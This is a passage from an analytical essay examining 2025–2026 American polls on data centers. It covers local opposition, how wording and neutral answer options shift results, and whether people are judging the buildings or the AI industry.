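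The local gap varies less between polls than the level of support does. Global Strategy Group polled 1,003 registered voters for Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, in April 2026, two days after Change Research finished its own survey. Nationally, 43% supported building data centers and 34% opposed it, compared with 36% and 53% in Change Research's survey. When asked about their own community, 35% supported it and 44% opposed it. The local gap was 8 points, against about 10 for Change Research.

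In POLITICO's January 2026 poll, half of adults backed building data centers in the United States and 37% backed building one within three miles of their home, a gap of 13 points. The firms' estimates of national support differ by 14 points, but their estimates of the gap differ by only about 5. However, all three firms asked the same people about both places, which lets respondents see that the place has changed. Gallup's split-sample experiment on nuclear power avoided that problem and also found a 14-point gap, although its two versions differed in more than place.

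### How many people say "not here"?

One survey asked people directly whether they held the NIMBY position. For Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), also commissioned by Climate Power, 5,428 people chose the statement closest to their view of AI data centers "close to where people live":

- 16% supported building them there, including near their own community.
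- 8% supported building them there, but not near their own community.
- 52% did not support building them there.
- 24% were not sure.

A third of all supporters picked the NIMBY statement, but they made up only about an eighth (8 of 60) of the people who did not want a data center near their own community. On these figures, most local opponents also object to building near other people.

The true share of NIMBYs is probably higher than 8%. The statement asks people to admit that they would impose on others what they refuse for themselves, and some may have chosen a more flattering answer. It also covers only sites near homes, so it leaves out people who are happy with data centers in the desert. Those people count as supporters when Change Research asks about the whole country, and as opponents here. They could be consistent, and not selfish, if they think data centers belong away from houses.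 Bell and colleagues would call them qualified supporters.

This alternative reading matters for the 28 points in Change Research's first survey. A voter asked about a building "across the United States" can picture it in an industrial park, but one "on a property near yours" would probably be on a residential street or among farms. The two questions therefore differ in the kind of place they suggest as well as in distance. To separate the two, a pollster could describe the same industrial park and vary only how far away it is.

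### People who already live near one

All of these polls ask people to imagine a distance. Comparing people by where they live gives a different and sometimes opposite result. In the POLITICO poll, 53% of people living within a mile of a data center would support building a new one, compared with 31% of those 20 or more miles away. Plautz and Marshall suggest that urban voters are used to data centers, while people in less crowded areas are seeing them for the first time.

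The 22-point difference that POLITICO found is too large to be chance. Even if only 100 of the 2,093 respondents lived within a mile of a data center and 500 lived 20 or more miles away, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points. But living near a data center may not be the cause.

Plautz and Marshall do not explain how the pollsters measured distance. If respondents estimated it themselves, the estimates were probably poor. Bove reports that in a Milltown Partners survey of 6,872 registered voters, 23% thought there might be a data center near their home, including 8% who were sure. He also gives the 8% as the share of opponents who live near one, which is a different claim.

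Seets and Radde (2026), in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, used an industry map instead and found that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center. Most of these people either do not know it is there or do not think of five miles as near. Those who do know may work in technology or follow the industry, and so like data centers for reasons unrelated to where they live.

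Seets and Radde found that people who live near an existing or planned data center were about as likely as everyone else to have heard of data centers, and held similar views on how data centers affect the environment, home energy costs and local jobs. Their analysis used a Pew Research Center survey of 8,512 adults from January 20–26, 2026, the week after the POLITICO poll. It has a better sample than that poll and probably a better measure of distance, but it covers the effects of data centers, not whether people would support building another. Someone who has lived beside a data center for years could think data centers are bad for the environment and still not mind a second one nearby.

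Global Strategy Group compared counties, which are a cruder measure than miles, but its comparison does include support and opposition. Voters in counties with existing or planned data centers were much like voters overall. The exception was rural counties with disputed projects, where 34% of voters had a favorable view of data centers and 46% an unfavorable one, compared with 39% and 35% nationally. Voters there were also more likely to have heard some or a lot about data centers in their community (54%, compared with 35% overall).

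A single survey cannot show whether local fights turn people against data centers. Global Strategy Group counted a county as contested if a project there had been canceled, or if residents or local government had resisted one. Counties where people already disliked data centers were more likely to meet this definition, though the fights may also have hardened opinion. The rural group had only 272 people, which gives its percentages a margin of error of about ±6 points even before weighting.

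### Who the neighbors are

The people who live near data centers today differ from those who will live near the planned ones. According to Seets and Radde, 87% of operating data centers are in urban areas, while 67% of the more than 1,500 in development are in rural areas. Nearly four in ten planned data centers are in counties that have none yet. Another 4% of Americans live within five miles of a planned data center but not of an operating one.

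City residents live among offices, warehouses and traffic, so a data center may not change much for them. In a farming county, the same building could be the largest for miles. POLITICO's 53% therefore mostly describes people for whom a data center is a small change, and it is a poor guide to how rural residents will react to their first one.

Party does not help explain why the nearest residents were the most favorable. American cities lean Democratic, and in the same POLITICO poll 49% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters supported building data centers in the country, compared with 61% of Donald Trump's. If data centers' neighbors were otherwise typical of their parties, they should have been slightly less supportive than people in the countryside. Something else must have made them more favorable, such as their age, their jobs, what they know about data centers or their experience of living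 near one.

The industry would like familiarity to be the explanation, because opposition would then fade after construction. The evidence for it is modest. If living near a data center reassured people, those within five miles of one should expect less harm from it, and voters in counties with data centers should be friendlier to them than average. Pew and Global Strategy Group found neither. Familiarity could still reassure people who live within sight or earshot of a data center, which neither organization measured. The only convincing test would be to interview the same residents before construction and again a few years after opening.

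Opposition also varied little by region in a December 2025 survey of 2,000 registered voters, which Caltech researchers ran through YouGov. More than 60% opposed an AI data center in their local area, and about a quarter were undecided. The South has three times as many operating data centers as the Northeast, according to Seets and Radde's count (1,209 against 397). Regions are too large for this to reveal much about people who live near a data center, but it suggests that local opposition does not simply rise or fall with the number of data centers.

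### Power plants and wind turbines

Energy researchers have studied this question for decades. In *Public Attitudes Toward Construction of New Power Plants*, Ansolabehere and Konisky (2009) asked Americans how they would feel about a new plant within 25 miles of their home. Most opposed a coal or nuclear plant, and most welcomed a wind farm. Because the distance was the same for every type of plant, the differences came from people's views of each technology, especially how much they expected it to harm the environment. Ansolabehere later designed a survey on data centers and drew a similar conclusion. He says in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* that Americans judge data centers as they do other large projects nearby, as a mixture of benefits and burdens.

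A question that fixes the distance at 25 miles cannot show how answers change as a plant gets closer. Carley, Konisky and colleagues (2020) reviewed three decades of surveys on energy infrastructure and found no consistent effect of living nearby. One difficulty is that researchers measure proximity in different ways. Some record miles to the site, while others record whether a resident can see it or lives in the same county. They also interview people at different times, some before construction and others years afterwards. A study of residents facing a proposal therefore measures something different from a study of residents who have lived beside a working plant for ten years.

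For *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors*, Hoen and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,705 people living near finished wind projects, all within five miles of a large turbine. Only 8% had a negative view of the turbine, but about a quarter of those within half a mile did. Distance therefore had a large effect, concentrated very close to the turbines. Selection may explain some of the mild attitudes, because people who hated the turbines could move away and people who moved in later knew the turbines were there.

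Wind turbines are probably a partial guide to data centers. The noise and sight of a data center are also worst next door, so it makes sense that support drops again between "your local area" and "a property near yours". That drop was 14 points in March 2025, 13 in December and about 8 in April 2026. But people also think that data centers, unlike turbines, use the town's water and raise power bills. Those burdens could plausibly reach everyone who shares a water system or an electricity supplier with a data center, which may be why support also drops between "across the United States" and "your local area". If data centers affected people only as turbines do, that drop should be small, since few people five miles from a turbine mind it, but Change Research found a drop of 9 to 14 points.

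## How much of the answer comes from the wording?

Between November 2025 and March 2026, four pollsters asked Americans about a data center close to home, and the share opposed ranged from 28% to 71%. That 43-point range is wider than any gap Change Research found between national and local support. Opinion was changing during those months, but the pollsters also worded the question differently, offered different answer choices and reached people in different ways.

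### Four local questions side by side

| Poll | Question | Answers offered | Asked alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard/MIT, November 2025 | A data center "in your area" | Support or oppose, with a neutral answer | A petrochemical plant, a car factory and an e-commerce warehouse |
| Change Research, December 2025 | Data centers in the local area | Support, oppose or not sure | Data centers in the country and on a nearby property |
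| POLITICO, January 2026 | A new data center within three miles of home | Support, oppose or neither | A train station, a highway, a shopping mall and other projects |
| Gallup, March 2026 | A data center in your area, to support AI technology in the U.S. | Strongly or somewhat favor, somewhat or strongly oppose | A nuclear power plant |

Gallup interviewed a random sample of adults by telephone, while the other three polls were online. YouGov questioned 1,000 members of its opt-in panel for Harvard and MIT, Change Research surveyed 1,520 registered voters, and the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,093 adults for POLITICO. The Harvard/MIT questionnaire also covered a large facility's effects on electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, according to the Salata Institute, so its respondents saw both benefits and drawbacks.

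The results below come from Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*, Change Research, Plautz and Marshall, and Gallup (2026). The last column shows the two-way share, which is opponents as a percentage of everyone who took a side. For Gallup, that is 71 ÷ (27 + 71), or 72%.

| Poll | Support | Oppose | No side | Opposed, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard/MIT | 40% | 32% | 28% | 44% |
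| Change Research | 36% | 52% | 12% | 59% |
| POLITICO | 37% | 28% | 36% | 43% |
| Gallup | 27% | 71% | 3% | 72% |

Among people who took a side, the range shrinks from 43 points to 29. About a third of the spread therefore reflects how many people took no side, which depends heavily on whether the pollster offered that option.

### The neutral option

The two-way share assumes that people who choose a neutral answer would divide like everyone else if they had to pick. Gallup's March poll offers a good check because another survey was in the field in the same weeks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives that survey's full results. The survey asked 1,330 adults about "the construction of new data centers in your area" and offered "neither" as an answer, which 30% chose. Opposition was 49%, compared with 71% in Gallup's poll, and support was 21%, compared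 with 27%.

The two surveys nearly agree once the neutral answers are removed, though their full results look far apart. Two other polls from that spring also nearly agree. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one of them, a telephone poll of 1,397 adults.

| Poll, 2026 | Method | Neutral answer? | Support / oppose | Opposed, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
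| Annenberg, February 17–March 20 | Mostly online, random recruitment | Yes | 21 / 49 | 70% |
| Gallup, March 2–18 | Telephone | No | 27 / 71 | 72% |
| Quinnipiac, March 19–23 | Telephone | No | 24 / 65 | 73% |
| Change Research, April 3–7 | Online, registered voters | No | 25–26 / 65 | 72% |

A 22-point range in opposition becomes a 3-point range, which is within sampling error. These are four separate polls, not a split-sample experiment, so their differences in method, population and wording could have canceled out, but it would be quite a coincidence if they all had.

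In Gallup's poll, 48% of respondents were strongly opposed and 23% somewhat opposed, compared with 31% and 18% in Annenberg's. The difference was larger for strong opposition, although neutral answers are supposed to attract people with weak opinions. Gallup's use of the telephone may have contributed, because its interviewers read out four answers, ending with "strongly oppose", and people who hear a list tend to remember the end of it.

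The name of the middle answer also affects how many people choose it. In June, the UVA National Security Institute asked nearly the same question as Gallup but listed "no opinion" between the favorable and unfavorable answers. About one in six people chose it, while a quarter of Annenberg's respondents chose "neither" that summer. Someone who has thought about data centers and is torn can honestly choose "neither", but "no opinion" sounds like an admission of ignorance. The two-way shares were again close, at about 79% for UVA and 81% for Annenberg.

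### POLITICO's three-mile series

POLITICO repeated its January question in July and October, which avoids most of the problem of comparing different pollsters. In July, 41% opposed a data center within three miles and 24% supported one, according to the technology news site BTW. Opposition had risen to 50% by October, according to POLITICO's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026). The pollster is named as Public First in January and PF Global in October, but POLITICO treats the results as one series.

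Opposition rose by 13 points between January and July, and support fell by 13. The share who took no side hardly moved (36% and then 35%), so the net shift was from support to opposition, though some individuals may have been undecided in between. Among people who took a side, the share opposed rose from 43% to 63%. Opposition rose most among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, from 33% to 53%, compared with 26% to 33% among Donald Trump's voters.

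People may understand the same wording differently from one poll to the next. In January, about a quarter of POLITICO's respondents did not know what a data center was or got its main function wrong. Fifteen percent chose descriptions such as a place where the public can play virtual reality games. By late October, 579 campaign ads mentioning data centers had aired in competitive races, and virtually all were negative. Some of the people who chose a wrong description in January presumably had a different idea of data centers by then.

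Annenberg's two surveys provide the best evidence that individuals changed their minds, because 1,241 people answered both. Opposition among them rose by 12.5 points between the spring and summer of 2026, with a margin of error of about 3.6, and a different mix of respondents can't explain that. Their answers were also less consistent on data centers than on AI. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers was 0.55 for local data centers and 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country, where 1 would mean that nobody had moved relative to anyone else.

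### Splitting up the 43 points

These trends make it possible to estimate how much of the original disagreement was real change. Change Research's two-way share of local opposition rose from 59% in December to 72% in April, and POLITICO's rose from 43% in January to 63% in July. Both work out at about 3.3 points a month. If opinion moved at that pace all winter, the differences between Gallup's 71% and the earlier polls divide roughly like this:

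| Poll | Points below Gallup | Removed by two-way shares | Real change by March | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard/MIT | 39 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Change Research | 19 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| POLITICO | 43 | 14 | 6 | 23 |

The neutral option and the passage of time are enough to explain why Change Research's results differ from Gallup's, but not why Harvard/MIT's and POLITICO's do. Interviewing people online rather than by telephone is an unlikely reason for the remaining difference, since Change Research also worked online. The phrase "within three miles" is also an unlikely reason, since it describes a fairly close site and should have raised opposition if it had any effect.

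Harvard/MIT and POLITICO both asked people to rate a data center as one item in a list of local projects. A person working down a list may treat a data center as one more ordinary building. In POLITICO's list, 57% supported low-income housing within three miles of their home and 50% supported a delivery warehouse. Public First used the format again in August 2026, in a poll about ten kinds of development. *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, reports that 46% opposed a data center in their community and 26% supported one, so 64% of those who took a side were opposed. Heatmap's August poll found that about 75% of all voters opposed one near their home.

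The list can't explain all of the difference, however. Global Strategy Group's April poll ran within days of Change Research's, but its two-way share was only 56%. In June, Axios reported a Milltown Partners poll in which 38% supported a data center near their home and 34% opposed one, for a two-way share of 47%. Some of these differences probably come from how each firm finds and weights its respondents. Careless respondents could also pull results toward an even split, but not by much. If a fifth of the people who took a side had clicked at random, a true share of 72% would appear as 68%.

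The sponsor's interests don't predict the result either. Climate Power paid for both Global Strategy Group's poll and the Blue Rose Research survey two months earlier, but the Blue Rose survey found far more opposition (a two-way share of 79%).

Polls that used the same panel company still found different levels of opposition. YouGov supplied the respondents for the Harvard/MIT poll, which found 32% opposed, and for the Economist and Caltech polls, which both found 60% or more opposed. The Caltech poll came only a month after Harvard/MIT's. Harvard/MIT's figure was low even for its own month. Another November survey, for the real estate company Redfin, found 47% opposed to new AI data centers in their neighborhood, according to Tom's Hardware's *Survey shows that nearly half of Americans don't want new data centers*.

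### Adding "AI" to the question

Some of these pollsters asked about "data centers" and others about "AI data centers". If AI is as unpopular as many surveys suggest, the label should affect the answers.

Change Research's April 2026 survey provides the most direct test, because it described data centers to half of its voters with a mention of AI and to the other half without one. Nationally, 35% supported building data centers and 55% opposed it when the description mentioned AI, compared with 37% and 51% when it did not. The survey's margin of error is ±2.0 points for all 2,702 voters, which implies about ±4 for a difference between the two halves. The 2-point difference in support is therefore well within the margin, and the 4-point difference in opposition is at its edge. For local and neighboring sites, the two descriptions produced almost the same results.

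The spring polls fit this. Gallup and Quinnipiac named AI in their questions and Annenberg did not, but the two-way shares in all three polls were within three points of each other.

Change Research's mention of AI was mild, though. Its voters read that data centers power technologies "such as" AI, while Gallup presented AI as the building's whole purpose. In January, Pew Research Center (2026) described buildings whose computers power streaming services, AI, online banking "and other things". None of these pollsters compared Gallup's description with Pew's on random halves of a sample, which would be a stronger test than the one Change Research ran. The label may also have lost its force because news about data centers was mostly about AI by April 2026, so voters may have thought of AI even when the question left out the word.

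In an early poll about AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed 2,000 Americans. One question asked which applications use "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", with the term chosen at random. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports that the choice of term changed the answers for nine of the ten applications on a list that included Google Search and industrial robots. Another question asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" needed careful management, and there the choice of term made no detectable difference.

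### What people mean by "AI"

Poll results on AI in general differ as much as those on data centers. In 2025, Ipsos found that 42% of Americans said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, while 41% said the reverse. The same year, Pew found 50% concerned about AI and 10% excited.

The two results are compatible because Ipsos asked for a judgment about products and services, while Pew asked about feelings. Someone can find a chatbot useful and still worry about where the technology is going. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll asked about concern and excitement separately, and found that 80% of adults were at least somewhat concerned and 35% were at least somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must have been both.

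For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 adults in October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, but others mentioned fitness trackers, search engines or something futuristic. The researchers then sorted people by whether they had considered only effects on individuals or also effects on society, such as lost jobs and surveillance.

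| What they considered | Share of sample | More benefits | Not more benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| Effects on society too | 36% | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven goes too far in concluding that the frame people had in mind explained the conflicting polls and entirely determined their answers. People were interviewed after they answered, so some may have been justifying a view they already held. People who dislike AI also have more reason to bring up its effects on society, and nobody was randomly assigned to a frame.

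The replication also didn't reproduce the result it was meant to explain. Second Raven found that 50% agreed and 20% disagreed, while Ipsos had found 42% and 41%. Even if all 500 people had been thinking about society, 39% would have disagreed based on the table, still below Ipsos's figure. Some other difference, in the sample or the answer options, must account for a good part of the gap.

There is stronger evidence that "AI" means different things to different people. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people defined AI in their own words. Some described a computation, some an imitation of human intelligence, and some a sentient being. Each then read one of five one-sentence definitions, all describing AI as finding patterns in large amounts of data. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding had changed. FrameWorks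 credits the definition with improving their answers to factual questions about AI, but everyone read a definition and answered the same questions twice, so practice may have helped too.

A local question is in one way easier to answer than a national question about AI. People may know little about data centers, but once a pollster has described one, most of them at least picture a building.

### Regulating and pausing AI

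The number of answer options also matters in questions about regulation. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, and 74% said no and 13% said yes. Annenberg offered three answers that spring, and 65% chose "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much".

The 9-point gap between 74% and 65% understates the difference between the surveys. The share who were content with the present rules or wanted fewer was 34% in Annenberg's survey and 13% in Quinnipiac's. A two-way share would not help here, because "about the right amount" is an opinion about policy, not a refusal to give one. In both surveys, a clear majority wanted more regulation.

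An answer that attaches conditions can draw people away from both sides. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports a July survey of 2,202 registered voters with three statements to choose from:

- 42% said data centers provide benefits but should have to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules.
- 29% said the costs outweigh the benefits and communities should limit construction.
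- 14% said data centers provide important benefits and communities should support them.

ARI added the first two answers to get its headline figure of 71% who want stronger rules or limits. An industry group could just as fairly add the first and third and report that 56% of voters see benefits in data centers. Bell and colleagues would call the 42% qualified supporters, and most polls on local data centers don't offer an answer that fits these voters' views.

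Wording mattered less when YouGov tested it on a pause in AI development. In the spring of 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause, a first poll found high support with a question that included an argument for the pause. YouGov then ran a second poll that randomly divided people into three groups. Support for a pause on some kinds of AI development was 58% with no argument, 61% with the argument in favor, and 60% with arguments on both sides. Support therefore didn't depend on including the argument in favor, but YouGov did not try the argument against by itself, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to a question that included only that argument.

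A pause is also easier to support than a refusal. In the Milltown poll, 49% backed a temporary national moratorium on new data centers, but only 34% opposed one near their own home. Taken at face value, this reverses the usual local gap, in which opposition is stronger close to home. But a voter who wants to settle who pays for the power lines before anyone builds can consistently support the moratorium without opposing a local data center.

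### The pull toward agreeing

Another weakness of the Ipsos statement is its agree-or-disagree format. Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster says to them, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Survey researchers call this acquiescence.

Suppose a share *a* of respondents agree with any statement, and a share *t* of the rest hold the view. The poll will then show *a* + (1 − *a*) × *t* in agreement. If one respondent in ten agrees automatically, Ipsos's 42% corresponds to a true 36%, while GovAI's finding that 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management would fall only to 80%. Acquiescence inflates the result most when real agreement is low, because more of the people who agree automatically don't hold the view.

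A pollster can measure automatic agreement by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. If everyone took a side and nobody agreed automatically, agreement with the two statements would add up to 100%. Any excess is *a*. It is simpler to replace the agree-or-disagree question with a choice between benefits and drawbacks, as Quinnipiac did when it asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. In that poll, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good.

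The GovAI result also shows why an experiment that finds no effect from wording can be less informative than it looks. When 82% agree with a statement as mild as "this needs careful management", different wording is unlikely to change many answers.

### What people read before they answer

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) kept the questions the same but varied the text people read first. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or none. Two texts explained that AI could cut buildings' energy use. The other two warned that AI in every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Within each pair, one text cited a scientist and the other a news article.

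Participants then placed their opinions on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each kind of text moved those opinions, compared with the group that read nothing.

| Opinion | Average with no text | After the positive texts | After the negative texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 9 | +21 | −29 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | 42 | −4 | +5 |

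Whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. The texts changed beliefs about their own subject substantially, but changed views on regulation only about a fifth as much. The positive texts' effect on regulation was not statistically significant, and the negative texts' effect was significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. Brodeur and colleagues had registered that prediction in advance, so the test is legitimate, but the evidence is modest.

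People answered minutes after reading the text, and some were probably repeating what it had just told them. The experiment therefore gives something like an upper limit on how much a preface changes people's opinions, but it is a good measure of how much a preface changes poll answers, which also come right after the text.

The same thing happened in Caltech's December 2025 data center poll. Everyone first read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in one month, as Clark and Halsey describe. A third also read that this much water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses, and another third that the electricity would run 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter. These comparisons made little difference. The experiment doesn't support the belief of some in the industry that people object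 to the water use because they have nothing to compare it with.

But every respondent read the basic figures, so the experiment can't show how the figures affected answers. More than 60% were opposed and at least a quarter were unsure, so more than 80% of those with an opinion were opposed. Change Research found 59% in the same week without mentioning water. The Caltech question also specified a "hyperscale" data center, the largest kind. Listing only drawbacks and then asking about a data center that large probably added a good deal to the opposition.

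### What wording does to the local gap

Small wording changes usually affected the results less than the answer choices and the material around the question did. Naming AI, adding an argument for a pause or comparing water use to swimming pools shifted results by a few points at most, but adding President Trump's name or a price on the monthly power bill shifted them more. Offering a neutral answer changed opposition by about 22 points, and a list of other buildings or a preface about costs may have changed it nearly as much.

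The neutral answer also accounts for most of the gap between national and local opposition in the Economist/YouGov poll of late spring 2026, which included that option only on the national question. Opposition was 48% nationally and 60% locally, but 69% and 71% among respondents who took a side.

Change Research offered voters the same choices for every location and still found more opposition locally than nationally. Among voters who took a side, opposition was 48% for the country and 59% for the local area in December, and 60% and 72% in April. In Global Strategy Group's April poll, the shares were 44% and 56%, also a 12-point difference.

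## Are people judging a building or the AI industry?

Wording accounts for only part of the extra opposition to a nearby data center. Residents may dislike the building, with its noise and its demand for power and water, or they may dislike the AI work done inside it. Pollsters can test this by asking about other buildings that share some of a data center's features but not its link to AI.

### Four facilities within ten miles

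The University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked a politically representative sample of 809 American adults how they would feel about having a facility built within ten miles of their home. It randomly assigned each person to only one facility (a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill), so respondents could not rank them.

The researchers chose the other three because each resembles data centers in some ways but not others. Warehouses also bring to mind a large technology company, Amazon, but they offer more permanent jobs and use fewer resources. Landfills take up land but are obviously necessary. Nuclear plants raise fears about safety and the environment, but people don't associate them with big business.

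People liked the warehouse most, followed by the nuclear plant, the data center and the landfill. Cole reports this order but not the size of the gaps. With only about 200 people per facility, the shares opposed to any two facilities would have to differ by about 10 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

Participants also rated how much the facility would benefit themselves, their neighborhood, their town or city, their state and the country. Data centers came last for local benefits but nearly matched nuclear plants for national ones. They were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. Across all four facilities, people's willingness to accept one depended largely on how much they thought it would benefit their town.

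When the researchers asked people to write down their thoughts, a third of those judging a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15% of those judging a data center, about 30 people, mentioned jobs, and a fifth of them doubted that the jobs would come.

The institute interpreted these results as a judgment of the AI industry. The researcher Maura Austin is more tentative in Kutner's *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (2026): "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers."

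The results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that people were judging a building. According to Cole, people thought about both data centers and warehouses in terms of what the town's economy would gain, but about nuclear plants in terms of safety. The experiment also had no data center without AI. A warehouse differs from a data center in its jobs, its use of power and water, and how familiar it is, any of which could explain why people preferred the warehouse.

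The institute has better evidence that people distrust data center developers, whom they rated the most willing of the four kinds of builder to break promises or hurt the community to get ahead. Cole thinks people see these developers this way because they bring the town so little. If so, the distrust comes from the deal developers offer and not from AI. But people who already distrust the AI industry may also refuse to believe in the promised jobs.

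### The Harvard/MIT comparison

Stephen Ansolabehere drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the Harvard/MIT survey of November 2025. He scored people's answers about each project from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), with .5 as neutral. According to the Salata Institute, e-commerce warehouses scored .61, car factories .57, data centers .51 and petrochemical plants .37. Supporters of the data center outnumbered opponents by 8 points, so a score of only .51 implies that the opponents felt more strongly.

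Most people expected both good and bad effects. Two-thirds thought a data center would raise electricity prices and 58% thought it would increase pollution, but nearly two-thirds also expected long-term jobs and about as many expected economic growth.

Ansolabehere then estimated how strongly each expectation was associated with support. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. Accounting for the other expectations cut that difference by about half. The 36-point figure is also based on a small group, since only 8% of respondents, or about 80 people, thought prices would fall.

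Expected quality of life in the community mattered most. Axios reports that it counted twice as much as electricity prices, while the Salata Institute says it was nearly three times as important as anything else in the survey. But asking whether a project would make a community a better place to live is close to asking whether it is a good project, so the two answers were bound to go together. Some people probably based their answer about quality of life on whether they liked the project.

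The five effects in the survey also didn't include anything about AI, so someone who opposed a data center because she feared AI could express that only by predicting a worse quality of life. Ansolabehere showed that Americans in late 2025 placed data centers among ordinary industrial buildings, but he could not have detected whether they were also judging AI.

### Did opinion change between the two?

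The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. In both, warehouses ranked first and data centers third out of four, ahead only of a landfill in one and a petrochemical plant in the other.

The level of support did change. The Virginia institute began its surveys in June 2026, at least seven months after Ansolabehere's, and by then opposition to data centers had risen in every repeated poll. If people had simply become more hostile to building, support for warehouses should have fallen too. Public First asked about both in January and August 2026. Support for a delivery warehouse within three miles was 50% in January, and support for a warehouse in the community was 44% in August. Support for data centers fell further, from 37% to 26%.

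Support for data centers fell by nearly twice as many points as support for warehouses. The wording changed between the two polls, so the 6-point fall for warehouses may not be real, but whatever turned people against data centers had little effect on support for warehouses. The cause could have been news about AI or about water and power bills.

Redfin's polls suggest the same. Tom's Hardware reports that in late 2025, people already opposed an AI data center more than they opposed apartment buildings or mixed-use developments. *Americans oppose AI data centres more than any building* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026, 53% opposed an AI data center nearby, more than opposed any other building in the poll.

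### Nuclear plants, coal plants and power lines

Gallup's March 2026 poll is a stricter comparison because it asked the same people nearly identical questions about a data center, which 71% opposed, and a nuclear plant, which 53% opposed. Each question named a national purpose. The data center would support AI technology, and the nuclear plant was "one of the ways to provide electricity for the U.S." The 18-point difference therefore combines reactions to the building with reactions to its purpose. In Gallup's detailed results, the difference also varies a great deal between groups.

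| Group | Oppose a nuclear plant | Oppose an AI data center | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 38% | 68% | 30 |
| Women | 67% | 76% | 9 |
| Aged 18–34 | 47% | 74% | 27 |
| Aged 55 and over | 59% | 69% | 10 |
| Republicans | 43% | 63% | 20 |
| Democrats | 57% | 75% | 18 |

Women opposed the nuclear plant almost as much as the data center, so Cole's statement that Americans would rather live near a nuclear plant may be true mainly of men and younger adults. Opposition to the data center ranged only from 63% to 76% across these groups, while opposition to the nuclear plant ranged from 38% to 67%. The difference between the two in each group depends mostly on how its members feel about nuclear power, so it is a poor measure of how they feel about AI.

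According to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, Heatmap's polling found that Americans are now more likely to support a coal power plant near them than an AI data center. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats this as proof that people's objections are mostly not about physical effects, since coal plants raise the death rate around them.

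That inference holds only if people rank buildings by the harm they do. The same essay points out that transmission lines, which do almost no harm, are about as unpopular as coal plants. Hardly anybody opposes a transmission line to protest against AI, so people can dislike a nearby structure far more than its effects justify.

### Ten kinds of development

In August, Public First polled 2,007 adults for ITIF about ten kinds of development. Data centers were the only kind that more people opposed than supported.

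| Development | Net support | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | +43 | 15% | 58% |
| Road or highway | +30 | 18% | 48% |
| Solar farm | +25 | 22% | 47% |
| Warehouse | +21 | 23% | 44% |
| Wind farm | +21 | 22% | 43% |
| Train station | +18 | 25% | 43% |
| Shopping mall | +16 | 26% | 42% |
| Office complex | +10 | 25% | 35% |
| Power plant or other electric infrastructure | +2 | 33% | 35% |
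| Data center | −20 | 46% | 26% |

The drop from power plants to data centers is the largest in the list. Even for nearby land with no other viable use, 49% of respondents preferred to leave it empty and 33% preferred a data center, so they were not just protecting land they would rather use for something else.

Seb Wride of Public First attributes the result partly to growing concern about AI in general. His best evidence comes from questions about what the country should build more of. For data centers that handle online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% were in favor and 24% opposed. For data centers that train AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% opposed. Net support was 20 points lower for the AI data centers (−2 against +18). The gap was 26 points among people planning to vote Democratic and 13 among those planning to vote Republican.

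This is close to the test that would settle the question, because only the building's use changes. But a person who prefers the banking data center isn't necessarily objecting to AI. Andy Masley, a blogger who argues that the backlash is about the buildings, notes that people may correctly assume the giant new data centers are for AI and older kinds are much smaller. Someone worried about her power bill would then have a reason to prefer the banking data center.

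The 20-point figure is probably also too high, because respondents could see the different uses side by side, which encourages people to distinguish between uses. In Change Research's April experiment, mentioning AI lowered net support for building nationally by only 6 points, though that may be too low because the mention was mild.

The ITIF poll also allows a rough comparison of how much a data center's purpose and location affect support. Net support was −2 for AI data centers in the country and −20 for "a new data center" in the respondent's community. If most people now picture an AI data center when they hear "data center," moving it to their own community lowers net support by about 18 points, and using it for AI instead of banking lowers it by about 20. These are only estimates because the questions differed in more than place, but they are consistent with people judging both the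 building and AI.

### The reasons people give

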